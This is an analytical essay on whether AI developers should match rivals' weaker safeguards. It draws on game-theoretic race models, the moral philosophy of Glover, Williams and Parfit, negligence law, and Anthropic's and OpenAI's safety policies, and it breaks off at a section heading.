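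Some shops similarly promise to match any lower price that a competitor offers. A competitor that cuts its prices then earns less on each sale without winning many customers, so prices can stay high. Tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games, also works by matching. A player cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move, so cheating brings a brief gain followed by retaliation.

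The invented payoffs in the table show when such a threat would work for two AI developers. In each cell, the first number is what the careful developer in the opening case earns in one period, and the second is what its rival earns.

| | Rival is careful | Rival is careless |
|---|---|---|
| Developer is careful | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Developer is careless | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If both stay careful for T periods, each earns 3T. Now suppose that the rival undercuts at the start and the developer matches it after k periods. The rival earns 4 for k periods and 2 for the remaining T − k:

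4k + 2(T − k) = 2T + 2k

This is more than 3T only if k > T/2. In a 12-month race, a rival that the developer matches after two months earns 28, compared with 36 for staying careful. If the developer takes nine months to respond, the rival earns 42, which is more than it would have earned by staying careful. The threat to match is also believable, because once the rival is careless, the developer earns 2 a month by matching it and only 1 by staying careful.

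However, a shrewd rival would wait until near the end of the race to undercut. If the developer takes k periods to respond, undercutting benefits the rival whenever fewer than 2k periods remain. For example, if the developer needs two months to respond, its rival can gain by dropping its safeguards in the last three months. If both know when the race will end, each has a reason to drop its safeguards before the other does, and their cooperation can unravel backwards from the end.

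Deterrence is easier because nobody knows when an AI race would end, or whether it would end at all. Suppose that the race has the same chance, c, of continuing from each period to the next, and that the developer never restores its safeguards after matching. If the developer takes k periods to respond, deterrence works when the race has at least an even chance of still going by then, which means cᵏ is at least 1/2. With a 90 per cent chance of continuing each month, the developer would have to respond within six months.

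### What the threat needs in order to work

Developers have to be able to see each other's safety levels, which are often hidden. Karnofsky points out in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that even a rival's capabilities can be hard to judge, especially when the rival is still training a model or using it only internally. A rival that can hide its safety cuts has little to fear from a threat to match them, and developers may retaliate by mistake against a rival that has cut nothing.

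Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) point out in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* that companies can invest in safety to different degrees, and that without clear agreements there may be no bright line between keeping to a standard and breaking it. They also mention a partial remedy from the study of repeated games, which is to be somewhat forgiving so that one error or misunderstanding doesn't start a cycle of retaliation. But a developer that waits for a second sign of carelessness takes longer to respond, which increases k and makes undercutting more attractive.

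OpenAI's requirement for rigorous confirmation involves the same trade-off. It protects the public from a hasty reaction, but it weakens the threat by slowing OpenAI's response. OpenAI also says only that it "could" adjust its safeguards, but a deterrent works best when the response is certain. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic justified its clause as a threat to rivals.

The rival must also lose something when others match it. In the payoffs above, its earnings fall by half, from 4 to 2. A group that publishes an open-weight model for prestige, or a company that thinks the dangers are imaginary, may lose nothing it cares about.

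With more than two developers, retaliation also harms developers that have done nothing wrong. If the developer at safety level 9 drops to 3 to punish the one at 3, it puts the developers at 8 and 6 at a disadvantage, and they will drop too if they have also promised parity. The careful developers then lose each other's cooperation, while the careless one may barely notice losing its advantage over one company.

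Safety matching differs from price matching between shops in who is harmed when the threat fails to deter a competitor. Askell and colleagues note that a price war is bad for the companies in it but mostly good for consumers, who get lower prices. When AI developers compete by cutting safeguards, people outside the industry bear much of the harm. If the careful developer carries out its threat, a terrorist who wants help with a pathogen can turn to two models without safeguards instead of one.

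The threat may still be worth making if it is likely enough to work. Suppose that a rival will drop its safeguards unless deterred. Its unguarded model would do 5 units of harm to the public, and the careful developer's model, if also unguarded, would do another 5. If the careful developer makes no threat and keeps its safeguards, the harm is 5. If it threatens to match, and the threat works with probability p, the expected harm is 10 × (1 − p), because both models are unguarded if the threat fails. The public is better off with the threat only if p is more than a half.

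The break-even point is much lower if the second unguarded model adds little risk. In the earlier figures for a biological attack, the first such model raised the yearly chance of an attack by 4.0 in a thousand and the second by 0.2. A threat to match would need only about a 5 per cent chance of success to break even (0.2/4.2). The deterrence argument is therefore most attractive where the no-added-risk argument already holds, and much less attractive for accidents, where a second careless model can do as much harm as the first.

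### Whether developers are in a prisoner's dilemma

The payoffs above form a prisoner's dilemma, because each developer earns more by being careless, whatever the other does, yet both prefer mutual care to mutual carelessness. The forum post *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* defines the dilemma this way but rejects the comparison with the AI race.

Many people in the industry describe their position in terms much like the prisoner's dilemma. In the summer of 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition, "Pacing the Frontier", which acknowledges that "intense competitive pressure" prevents any one company from slowing down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* calls the situation a classic example of the dilemma. It also quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, saying that pacing more capable models is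 in everyone's interest.

Karnofsky strongly disagrees. In a July 2025 80,000 Hours interview, *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, he accepts that racing would be wrong if everybody wanted to go slower and sped up only to beat the rest. Racing would then be like littering, where the world is better off if everyone who thinks like you refrains. But he thinks too many AI developers don't want to slow down. Some don't believe in the risks, and some may be content with a 10 per cent chance of destroying the world if it comes with a 10 per cent chance of building the most successful business in history. He says nobody would accuse you of defecting in a prisoner's dilemma if you tried to kill tigers that were attacking you in the wilderness.

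Karnofsky also considers what would happen if everyone who shares his worries left the AI companies. He expects progress would slow only slightly, because the remaining companies would take up the investment and much of the talent. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, asked whether those companies might feel less pressure and take fewer risks. Karnofsky replied that most of the effect would come from having fewer people working on AI.

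Karnofsky is not neutral, since he has a large financial stake in Anthropic through his wife, who is its president and one of its founders. Still, his claim is fairly modest, since it requires only that some capable developers prefer to race. Altman's remarks suggest that OpenAI may not be one of them, but they don't cover the companies just behind the frontier, which Karnofsky was more worried about in February 2026.

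Other critics reject the dilemma for nearly the opposite reason. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could match people at a wide range of mental tasks, is not in a developer's or country's own interest. On this view, people overestimate what the winner would gain, and racing makes opponents more likely to race too. Grace (2026), in *An easy coordination problem?*, asks what makes it so hard to agree not to build more dangerous AI. She points out that four of the people who supposedly can't resist the race say that AI poses a huge and imminent risk.

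These views differ on what the rival prefers, and a threat to match affects each kind of rival differently. The table shows invented payoffs for a rival facing a careful developer.

| Kind of rival | Both careful | Only the rival careless | Both careless | Effect of a threat to match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tempted to undercut | 3 | 4 | 2 | Deters it, if the response is fast enough |
| Would rather be careful if others are | 3 | 2.5 | 2 | Deters nothing, since it had no wish to undercut |
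| Eager to race | 3 | 5 | 4 | None, since it prefers a careless race to a careful one |

Only the rival in the first row is in a prisoner's dilemma. The rival in the second row is in a stag hunt, named after a story about hunters who can catch a stag together but may each settle for a hare if they doubt the others. Commercial rewards for safety can create this situation. Williams and colleagues note that a reputation for safety may attract customers, partners and talented staff, in which case a company gains less by cutting safeguards when its rivals don't.

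The rival in the last row is the one Karnofsky describes. If he is right, matching its safeguards would lower safety without deterring anyone. A company therefore can't easily use his account of the race to defend a competitor clause as a deterrent. It would have to rely on the arguments about added risk or losing the lead.

### What formal models of the race find

Askell and colleagues set out the conditions under which a company would cooperate, meaning that it keeps its investment in safety at an acceptable level. Let p be the probability that it assigns to the other company cooperating. The company cooperates if

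p × a + (1 − p) × b > p × c + (1 − p) × d

where a is its payoff if both cooperate, b if only it cooperates, c if only the other does and d if neither does. Cooperation becomes more likely if the companies trust each other more (a higher p), gain more from mutual cooperation, lose less when the other lets them down, gain less from letting the other down, or suffer more when nobody cooperates.

With the prisoner's dilemma payoffs, the left side is 1 + 2p and the right side is 2 + 2p, so no amount of trust makes being careful the better choice in a single round. For the stag hunt in the second row of the table, if being careful alone still earns 1, the condition becomes 1 + 2p > 2 + 0.5p, or p > 2/3. A company that is 70 per cent confident that its rival will be careful therefore stays careful, while one that is 60 per cent confident does not. A competitor clause could do harm if rivals take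 it as a sign that the company is preparing to lower its safeguards. Askell and colleagues warn of vicious cycles in which each company trusts the other less because the other trusts it less.

They also ask why drug companies, which gain from reaching the market early, don't race to the bottom on safety. They think the most plausible reason is that regulation, liability and customers make unsafe products expensive, which raises the minimum level of safety to one that most people accept. They consider these incentives weaker in AI. Single-round games like theirs probably make cooperation look harder than it is, since real companies deal with each other repeatedly. But the researchers note that if AI progress is very fast, the race may more closely resemble a single-round game.

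*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) examines such a race. Several teams compete to build the first AI, which they expect to be very powerful, and each can go faster by skimping on safety. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) uses a similar set-up. In a simple version, a team with capability c chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1, and the team with the highest c − s wins. The chance that the winner's AI causes a disaster is 1 − s. Everyone gets 0 in a disaster. Otherwise the winner gets 1 and each loser gets 1 − e, where e is "enmity", how much a team minds another team winning.

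Suppose that two teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the other team can overtake it only by choosing a level just below s − Δ. Winning at that level is worth about s − Δ to the second team, while losing is worth (1 − e) × s. It therefore prefers to overtake if

s − Δ > (1 − e) × s, which means s > Δ/e

So the leader can't choose a safety level above Δ/e, its lead divided by the enmity between the teams, without giving the other team a reason to cut corners and win. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, where losing is as bad as a disaster, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70 per cent. If the enmity is only 0.5, the leader can choose 0.6 and the chance falls to 40 per cent. If the lead shrinks to 0.1 with an enmity of 1, the chance rises to 90 per cent. These percentages aren't forecasts,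 but they show why a close race between hostile teams is dangerous even when the leader would prefer to be careful.

Armstrong and colleagues find that additional teams and greater enmity can both increase the danger, especially when taking risks matters more than skill. The danger also grows as teams learn more about each other's capabilities. Teams in this model choose their level of safety only once, so they can't use what they learn to punish anyone. They mainly learn how much safety they must give up to win. The finding therefore doesn't refute the deterrence argument, even though that argument depends on developers seeing each other's safeguards.

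Deterrence has a better chance in the repeated races that Han and colleagues study. They use evolutionary game theory, in which players copy strategies that earn more instead of working out the best one in advance. *To regulate or not* (2019) includes players who always take safety precautions, players who never do, and conditional players, who follow tit for tat. Earlier research found that tit for tat could promote cooperation and outperform constant defectors in repeated games.

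Tit for tat works less well in a race than in an ordinary repeated game, because finishing first brings a big prize. *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* (2020), also by Han and colleagues, explains that players who completely ignore safety can always take this prize from safe ones. A conditional player gives such an opponent a head start, since it has nothing to copy until the second round. The head start could decide a race of two rounds but would hardly matter in a race of fifty. *To regulate or not* therefore examines over what time-scale conditional safety can work, and when it needs support from other measures.

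Larger groups create a further problem. The survey *Evolutionary game theory* (2023) describes a version in which conditional players act safely only if the others in the competition did so before. If "the others" means all of them, one reckless player makes every conditional player unsafe, much as the developer at 3 lowers the safety standards of the developers at 9, 8 and 6.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Speed improves a company's chance of reaching AGI first, while safety lowers the risk of catastrophe but delays AGI. When the same total resources are spread over more companies, each devotes a larger share to speed, and both the pace of development and the risk of catastrophe increase. Giving every company more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it also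 makes AGI safer depends on the number of companies. When there are few, they may spend the extra resources on both safety and speed.

The researchers also identify a critical number of companies above which the expected value of achieving AGI turns from positive to negative for each company, yet they still race. In UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would affect a company whether or not it had joined the race, so it may as well join and hope to win.

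Suppose that a catastrophe would cost a company 100, and that the chance of one is 20 per cent if the company stays out. It then expects to lose 20. If it becomes the fifth competitor, the chance rises to 22 per cent, but it also has a one-in-five chance of winning a prize of 30 if there is no catastrophe. Its expected payoff is

−0.22 × 100 + 0.78 × 0.2 × 30 ≈ −17.3

The company enters because losing 17.3 is better than losing 20, even though entering makes a catastrophe more likely for everyone. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a similar "suicide region", in which competition forces companies to invest and deploy as fast as they can despite expecting a loss. According to that paper, verifying each other's research slows the race during development but makes it less stable near the end, when one competitor may be about to break away. This is consistent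 with deterrence being weak in the last few periods, when retaliation comes too late to matter.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues conclude that if a company can convincingly commit to more safety and slower development, its competitors should slow down too, which can leave all of them better off. This result assumes that the competitors also fear a catastrophe, so it may not hold for the eager racers Karnofsky describes. Where it holds, a company makes its rivals safer by convincing them that it will stay cautious. A company that has promised to match its least safe rival can't do that, because it has told its rivals that it will become less cautious as soon as one of them does.

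## The ethical case for keeping one's own standard

The arguments so far have all concerned the effects of matching: whether it adds risk, protects a lead, deters a rival or starts a race to the bottom. The own-standard view starts instead with the people whom a developer's models put at risk. The reasoning behind it has four steps:

1. A developer answers for the risks that its own systems impose on people.
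2. What makes such a risk unacceptable is what it does to those people: how likely it is to harm them, how badly, and whether they agreed to it or gain from it.
3. A rival's worse conduct changes neither the developer's responsibility nor what its systems do to people.
4. So a rival's worse conduct does not, by itself, lower the standard that the developer has to meet.

This argument doesn't establish how high the standard should be, so a developer with poor safeguards could accept all four steps without changing its practices.

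A developer that keeps its own standard can still change its safeguards when new facts about consequences justify it. For example, after a lax developer's release, companies that sell synthetic DNA might start screening every order, which would make instructions for making a pathogen much less useful. The careful developer might then need fewer filters because the public would be safer. It might need stricter safeguards if a rival's more powerful model made its own harmless-looking answers more useful to attackers.

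The claim most open to attack is that a rival's conduct changes nothing. If a terrorist can already get the same help elsewhere, a careful developer that releases a model without safeguards may cause no harm that wouldn't have happened anyway. The dispute is then over whether the developer is responsible only for the risk its model adds, or also for harm that someone else would otherwise have caused. Philosophers have argued about this since the 1970s, mostly with examples about weapons and murder.

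### "If I don't, someone else will"

In *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975), Jonathan Glover considers a scientist who takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons. The scientist agrees that it would be better if his country did no such research, but points out, correctly, that someone else will do it if he refuses. People defended British arms sales to South Africa in a similar way. Glover observes that if this excuse works, almost any wicked job can be defended, since somebody will always be willing to be a hired killer or a guard in a death camp. Few people would accept the excuse in those cases, but it is hard to say what is wrong with it, especially for a consequentialist, who judges acts by their consequences, as Glover does in the essay.

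Sometimes people who use the excuse mean only that their act will make very little difference. Glover thinks this argument often rests on an illusion of scale. A donation that saves one person from starving does little to reduce a famine, but that person's life matters as much as it would if nobody else were hungry. In the invented figures used earlier, a second unguarded model raised the yearly chance of a biological attack by only 0.2 in a thousand, compared with 4.0 for the first. If an attack would kill 100,000 people, that 0.2 amounts to 20 expected deaths a year. Few people would excuse a company that killed 20 people a year in some other way because its rival killed 400.

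Derek Parfit (1984) makes a related point in *Reasons and Persons*. It may be irrational to worry about a one-in-a-million chance of killing one person. But if nuclear engineers ignored every one-in-a-million chance that a component would cause a catastrophe on a given day, there would fairly soon be a catastrophe, because there are many reactors, each with many components. Small chances add up in the same way for a model that people use millions of times a day.

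In other cases each act has an effect too small for anyone to notice. Glover imagines 100 armed bandits who raid a village and each steal one villager's lunch. A week later they return, but have moral doubts about doing it again. Each of the 100 bowls holds 100 beans, so each bandit takes one bean from every bowl. Nobody can notice the loss of one bean, and the bandits leave satisfied that none of them has harmed anyone, although the villagers are as hungry as the week before.

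Glover concludes that when harm is a matter of degree, someone who contributes a hundredth of it has done a hundredth of the harm, not none. He calls this the principle of divisibility. It applies to risk creep because risk is also a matter of degree. If 100 releases together double the chance of an attack, each developer is responsible for part of the increase, even if nobody could measure the effect of its own release.

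The principle does not apply when an act makes no difference at all. In a later draft paper, *What We Together Do* (1988), Parfit gives the example of wounded men lying thirsty in the desert. Many people each have a pint of water to pour into a cart, which will carry it out for the men to share. While the cart has room, each pint gives every man another drop, and people ought to add theirs. Once it is full, another pint spills over the side, and there is no reason to add it. A developer that says its safeguards no longer matter is claiming that they make no difference, like a pint poured into a full cart.

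Glover rejects the common reply "What if everyone did that?" for cases where one person's act really makes no difference. He draws on the philosopher David Lyons, who argued that the answer depends on how fully we describe the act. A scientist might take a weapons job that an equally qualified person would otherwise take. If every scientist in that position did the same, the outcome would be no worse than if they all refused. If the description leaves out the fact that someone else would take the job, the question becomes more demanding but also dangerous. By the same reasoning, a country in a nuclear standoff might disarm because the world would be better if every country did, and then be destroyed.

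Glover finds side effects a more promising reason to refuse. A scientist who refuses the job can look for more useful work, and his refusal may slightly lower the standing of weapons research among his colleagues. He can also campaign against such research without looking like a hypocrite. If he takes the job and deliberately works slowly, he has to keep up a deception that may spread to the rest of his life. Glover also describes spirals, in which each act encourages more of the same, as when people abandon a currency because others are abandoning it.

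These side effects are probably stronger for the careful developer than for most scientists. It would struggle to persuade governments to require filters that it had just removed, and removing them could start its own spiral, a race to the bottom. Glover concedes that an obscure scientist with a large family and no other offers might be right to take the job, partly because few people would notice his refusal. That reason doesn't apply to a leading AI company. Still, a defence based on side effects works only when they favour keeping the filters. If the developer could remove them secretly and without other consequences, this defence would give it no reason to keep them.

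### George and the keener chemist

The philosopher Bernard Williams suggested a different kind of reason in 1973, when he criticised utilitarianism, the consequentialist view that people ought to do whatever produces the most well-being. In one of his examples, George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry. He is in poor health, has small children and cannot find work. Notre Dame's *Bernard Williams, “Against Utilitarianism”* recounts that an older chemist offers to get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical warfare. George says he can't accept because he opposes such research. The older man isn't keen on it either, but replies that George's refusal won't make the job go away, and that it will go instead to a man who will pursue the research much more zealously.

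A utilitarian would tell George to take the job, since his family would be better off and the weapons would be developed more slowly. According to Pomona College's *Utilitarianism and Integrity* (2021), Bernard Williams objected that utilitarianism makes people responsible for too much, including what other people do. He thought each of us is specially responsible for our own actions. If the zealous chemist develops a new nerve agent, that is his doing, even if George could have slowed him down. George has also built part of his life around opposing such weapons, and Williams thought it absurd to expect him to set that commitment aside whenever someone else's plans change the calculation.

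This supports the claim that a developer is responsible for its own systems in a way that it isn't for its rivals'. But the support is weaker for a company than for a person, because a company doesn't have convictions the way George does and can replace the people who wrote its policies. The engineers it asks to remove the filters may be much closer to George's position.

Bernard Williams did not think a person's commitments should always take priority. In another of his examples, a traveller called Jim meets an army captain who is about to have twenty innocent prisoners shot. The captain offers to release nineteen if Jim shoots one. Williams thought the utilitarian was probably right that Jim should accept, but denied that this was as obvious as utilitarianism makes it seem.

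Glover was not convinced. He compares such a refusal to a principle from Solzhenitsyn's Nobel lecture, that lies may come into the world and even dominate it, but not through me. He worries that people who act on this principle keep their own hands clean while others suffer the consequences. If Jim simply couldn't bring himself to shoot, Glover would admire his character but think he had made the wrong decision. He has less sympathy for a Jim who refuses because an article by Bernard Williams has led him to think he must preserve his integrity, even if nineteen more people die. Glover also doubts that moral feelings are always a good guide, since an atheist brought up to go to church may still feel guilty about lying in bed on a Sunday morning.

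The objection that someone who refuses is only keeping their own hands clean is serious when the refusal leads to deaths. It is much weaker against a developer that keeps its safeguards, because doing so mostly loses shareholders money and inconveniences some biologists. The objection would be stronger if keeping the safeguards gave the lead to someone dangerous.

In that situation, the careful developer is more like George than like Glover's scientist. The scientist would do the same work as his replacement, but George would do less harm than the man who would otherwise take the job, and that is the main reason for thinking George should accept it. The argument that a careful developer should stay near the front works the same way. But George would lose that justification if he took the job and then worked as zealously as the other man would have, and so would a developer that entered the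 race to be the careful one and then matched the least careful.

The careful developer might also say that matching is only fair, since it pays for filters while its rival takes its customers. Glover illustrates fairness with people pushing a car uphill. Anyone who stops pushing makes it harder for the rest, whereas someone who doesn't vote makes it no harder for others to vote. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021) replies that people who care about fairness may object to shirking even when it burdens nobody. The lax developer is behaving unfairly on either account, because its cheaper model makes it harder for the careful one to compete. But that is a complaint against the lax developer, and perhaps against a government that tolerates it. If the careful developer lowered its own standard in response, it would endanger people who might die in an attack and who have done nothing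 unfair.

### Harm that several people do together

Consequentialists have another way to criticise a developer for omitting safeguards that would make no difference. Kagan (2011) describes the general problem that the results are bad when enough people act in a certain way, but it seems to make no difference what any one of them does. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit imagines that X and Y shoot him at the same time, and that either shot alone would have killed him. Each can truthfully say that Parfit would have died anyway, but it would be absurd to conclude that neither did anything wrong. Parfit proposed that an act can be wrong, even if it harms nobody, because it is one of a set of acts that together harm people.

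This seems to be what the own-standard view needs. If the careful and lax developers both offer unguarded models, both act wrongly, even though each can say that the other's model would have been enough for a terrorist. However, Parfit also had to define the group that does the harm, and he chose the smallest group such that the harm would not have happened if all its members had acted differently. This definition excludes irrelevant people, such as Fred Astaire in Parfit's example, but it can also exclude someone who directly kills the victim.

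Suppose that X tricks a man into drinking poison that will kill him painfully within minutes. Y knows this, and can save another person's life by doing something that will also kill the poisoned man immediately and painlessly. Y does it, but wouldn't have if X hadn't poisoned the man. X could therefore have prevented the death without Y's help, so the smallest group that could have prevented it contains only X. Parfit thinks Y acts rightly.

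The example is a problem for the own-standard view, because a competitor clause can put a developer in Y's position. If the careful developer drops its filters only because the lax one has none, the lax developer could have prevented the harm by having filters, since the careful one would then have kept its own. By Parfit's definition, the lax developer alone is responsible. The careful developer would belong to the responsible group only if it would have dropped its filters anyway.

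A developer that matches a competitor can't always claim that its conduct makes no difference. If two developers have each promised to match the other and both have removed their filters, either could get the other to restore its filters by restoring its own. The careful developer's case is also weaker than Y's. Y knows that the victim is about to die and acts to save a life, whereas a developer rarely knows that an attack will happen regardless and may be acting mainly to save money.

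Parfit abandoned his appeal to groups in his 1988 draft. He came to think that X and Y act wrongly together when they both shoot, but that neither acts wrongly as an individual if we judge only by what each act actually changes. This weakens any attempt to use his earlier view to condemn each developer. But he adds that what people ought to do in practice, and whether we should blame them, depend on what they have reason to believe when they act.

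He explains the difference with a flooded mine. Ten miners are trapped together in one of two shafts, and are equally likely to be in either. The rescuers can close only one of three floodgates. The first saves all ten if they are in one shaft but nobody if they are in the other, and the second does the reverse. The third saves nine wherever they are. The rescuers should close the third, since it saves nine for certain while each of the others saves five on average, even though they could save all ten if they knew which shaft the miners were in.

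A developer that doesn't know whether its safeguards still matter is in a position like the rescuers'. Parfit argues that when a better choice can't make things worse, and there is even the slightest chance that enough others will choose it too, a consequentialist ought to choose it. Safeguards have drawbacks, so the slightest chance isn't enough for a developer. Suppose that keeping the filters lowers well-being by 1 unit, and that they would prevent 50 units of harm, but only if the lax developer also added filters. Keeping them is worthwhile if the chance of that is more than 2 per cent.

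Parfit also considers a case in which the two gunmen agreed beforehand to shoot. If neither would have fired without the agreement, each acted wrongly by agreeing, because that made the other likely to shoot. Publishing a competitor clause is not an agreement to drop safeguards, but if it makes rivals more likely to drop theirs, the company can't later excuse itself by saying that their models had already made its own safeguards pointless.

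### Where the two approaches agree and disagree

Consequentialists and people who hold the own-standard view often recommend the same thing for different reasons. Suppose thieves have copied the careful developer's model and published its weights, so the security measures that kept the weights secret no longer protect anyone. A consequentialist would drop the measures because the money could do more good elsewhere. Someone who holds the own-standard view can agree because the measures no longer reduce anyone's risk, regardless of how low a rival's standards are.

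The two approaches can disagree when a safeguard protects nobody because attackers have an alternative. Suppose the careful developer somehow knows that every terrorist its filters turn away will get identical help from the lax model within the hour. A consequentialist would remove the filters if there were no side effects. On the own-standard view, a developer that removed them would be giving terrorists serious help with a pathogen, and their ability to get it elsewhere would be no excuse.

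The own-standard view is weakest in this case, because the filters don't benefit any potential victim. If a risk is unacceptable only because of how it affects the people exposed, it isn't clear what is unacceptable here. Defenders of the view have to add that people have a claim against anyone who would help to kill them, even if someone else would do so instead. The death-camp guard example makes this plausible, but a strict consequentialist will not accept it. The disagreement matters less in practice, because no developer is this certain about what attackers will do.

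Now suppose that the filters make 2 of 100 would-be attackers give up, while the other 98 switch to the lax model. If 5 per cent of those who use an unguarded model succeed, the expected number of attacks is 4.9 with the filters and 5.0 without them. If each attack would kill 10,000 people, removing the filters adds 1,000 expected deaths, even though a company might not consider a rise of about 2 per cent in attacks meaningful.

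A consequentialist would weigh those deaths against the filters' drawbacks and almost certainly keep the filters. On the own-standard view, the developer owes those people protection, however small a share of the total danger they represent. The two views could lead to different decisions if the filters did great harm in other ways. If they blocked research on a vaccine that would save 1,100 lives, the consequentialist would remove them for a net gain of 100 lives. Someone who holds the own-standard view might object to exposing some people to murder to save others.

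Lowering a standard might also prevent a catastrophe. Suppose a reckless group is about to release a model with a 10 per cent chance of causing one. A careful developer could cut that chance to 4 per cent by releasing a defensive model before it has finished testing it, but the defensive model carries a 1 per cent risk of its own. The total risk would fall to about 5 per cent, so a consequentialist would release the defensive model.

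The own-standard view can allow this too, because the defensive model would save lives. The reckless group's conduct matters only because it endangers those lives. Anthropic's original exception for an "extreme emergency" followed similar reasoning. This reasoning would not justify removing safeguards unrelated to the emergency. If the developer's biology filters don't slow down the defensive work, they should stay, whereas safety parity would lower them to the reckless group's level.

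The two approaches could still lead to different decisions in closer cases. If the rushed model cut the reckless group's risk only to 5 per cent and carried a 4 per cent risk of its own, the total would fall to about 9 per cent. A consequentialist who considers only the total would support the release. But the developer would be imposing a substantial new risk on people who never agreed to it, and someone who thinks the developer is specially responsible for its own actions might require a larger benefit. An absolute ban on lowering safeguards would rule out the release in both cases. Glover warns that too many absolute prohibitions can leave people with no way to escape a disaster.

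### Negligence and shared liability

Judges and legal scholars have considered both the excuse that nobody else takes a precaution and the excuse that taking it would have made no difference. The best-known American ruling on common practice concerns two tugs, the Montrose and the Hooper, which were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York in March 1928. Each lost a barge in a gale off the New Jersey coast. A weather bureau sent out forecasts by radio twice a day, and four other tows had taken shelter at the Delaware Breakwater. The Montrose and the Hooper missed the forecasts because their only radio sets belonged to the captains and weren't working. Only one company on that coast generally equipped its tugs with radios.

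The appeals court still held the tugs liable. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Learned Hand wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices, and that courts must ultimately decide what care requires. He added that some precautions are so important that neglecting them is inexcusable even if everyone does it. A suitable radio was cheap and reasonably reliable, he noted, and could warn a tug's crew of dangers they couldn't discover any other way.

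By this reasoning, neither the lax developer's safeguards nor the practice of the whole industry would set the legal standard for the careful developer. Common practice still counts as evidence, because Hand thought that reasonable care is usually common care. His more sweeping statement went further than the case required, since some tugs had radios and others didn't. He wrote that in that situation a court could at least say that those who thought the device necessary were right, "and the others too slack".

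The opening case is similar, since one developer has filters and the other does not. Because the careful developer's filters work, it is harder for the lax one to argue that filters are impractical, and it would be harder for the careful one to defend removing them.

*The T.J. Hooper* does not deal with the excuse that more care would have made no difference, because Hand found that properly equipped tugs would have received the forecasts and that prudent masters who heard them would have taken shelter. Williams and colleagues at GovAI address this excuse with a hypothetical case about asbestos. A worker has been employed at five mines, none of which protected him, and exposure at any two is enough to cause mesothelioma, a cancer. Each company could argue that he would have become ill even if it had protected him. At least four of the five would have had to protect him to prevent the disease.

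Even so, Williams and colleagues explain, courts in some jurisdictions would hold every company liable. Claimants normally have to show that the harm would not have happened without the defendant's conduct, but some legal systems relax this test when several parties contributed. The relaxed test also avoids a problem with Parfit's smallest group. His definition doesn't identify a single group, because any four of the five companies would fit it, but a court can ask which companies exposed the worker.

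This kind of rule applies only if the careful developer contributed to the harm. In the asbestos case, all five mines exposed the worker. But if a terrorist used only the lax developer's model, the careful developer's model played no part in the attack, even though it was also unguarded. Williams and colleagues have in mind cases where several models contribute to harming one person, such as when they are used to create sexual images of someone without consent. An attack in which a terrorist used both models to make a pathogen would be closer to the asbestos case.

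If victims sue a developer that has weakened its safeguards, they could use its own safety framework and test results to show that it foresaw the harm. The public acknowledgement that OpenAI's clause requires would also help their case. Williams and colleagues consider such liability a real risk in principle, though they have not done a full legal analysis. Hand's ruling suggests that a company could still be liable if it never looked for dangers or introduced safeguards, since the owner of the Montrose and the Hooper was liable for failing to provide a precaution that it had never adopted.

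## What developers have done under competition

The careful developer in the opening case would be matching downward in practice if it switched off its biology filters and gave the lax developer's model as the reason. Most of the evidence about real companies shows only part of this. A company can rewrite its policy so that it may drop its filters one day, yet leave them running. It can also loosen filters because they block too many legitimate biologists, whatever its rivals do. There is plenty of evidence that companies have weakened their policies, some that they have lowered safeguards, and a few statements from companies that rivals were the reason, but these mostly come from different cases.

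### Whether anyone has used a competitor clause

The main assessments of company policies don't identify any developer that has publicly invoked a competitor clause. This is only weak evidence that none has, because the assessments mostly cover what the policies permit and were not designed to find cases where a clause was used.

Outsiders would be most likely to notice if OpenAI used its clause, because the company has promised to acknowledge it publicly. Google DeepMind has made no such promise, and Meta and Microsoft may have nothing to announce, because they consider rivals' models before deciding whether a safeguard is needed. OpenAI publicly compared gpt-oss with rival models, but it had already judged gpt-oss to be below the threshold at which its clause applies.

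The evidence is better for Anthropic, whose current policy lets it justify decisions partly by marginal risk. The February edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rated the risk from known chemical and biological weapons "very low but not negligible" and the risk from novel ones low, with substantial uncertainty. It stated that each rating held for both marginal and absolute risk, so neither depended on a rival being worse.

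However, Anthropic used "absolute risk" in an unusual sense, to mean the risk there would be if every developer had models and practices like its own. A company that applies this test can't excuse weak safeguards by pointing to a careless rival, because the test treats the rival as if it had the same models and practices as the company. But the test also leaves out the danger from real rivals, so the careful developer in the opening case could report a low absolute risk while the lax developer's model made the actual danger high.

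Competition affected the report's overall conclusion. Anthropic argued that the benefits of its work outweighed the risks, both because the risks were low and because staying at the frontier let it do useful things, such as making safety practices practical enough for others to adopt. It expected the second reason to become "more load-bearing" if the risks rose. Anthropic could therefore justify a fairly dangerous model in a future report by citing the need to stay competitive, without claiming that the model adds little risk. Anthropic also conceded that its progress might help other developers build dangerous models sooner, without equally good safeguards.

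Anthropic's August risk report again covers both absolute and marginal risk, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). In it, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents (Axios, *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). A company that only wanted to look safe beside its rivals would have had little reason to raise that estimate.

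These ratings are still Anthropic's own. METR (2026) reviewed the February report's section on automated research and concluded that it did not adequately support a rating of "very low".

### How the policies have changed

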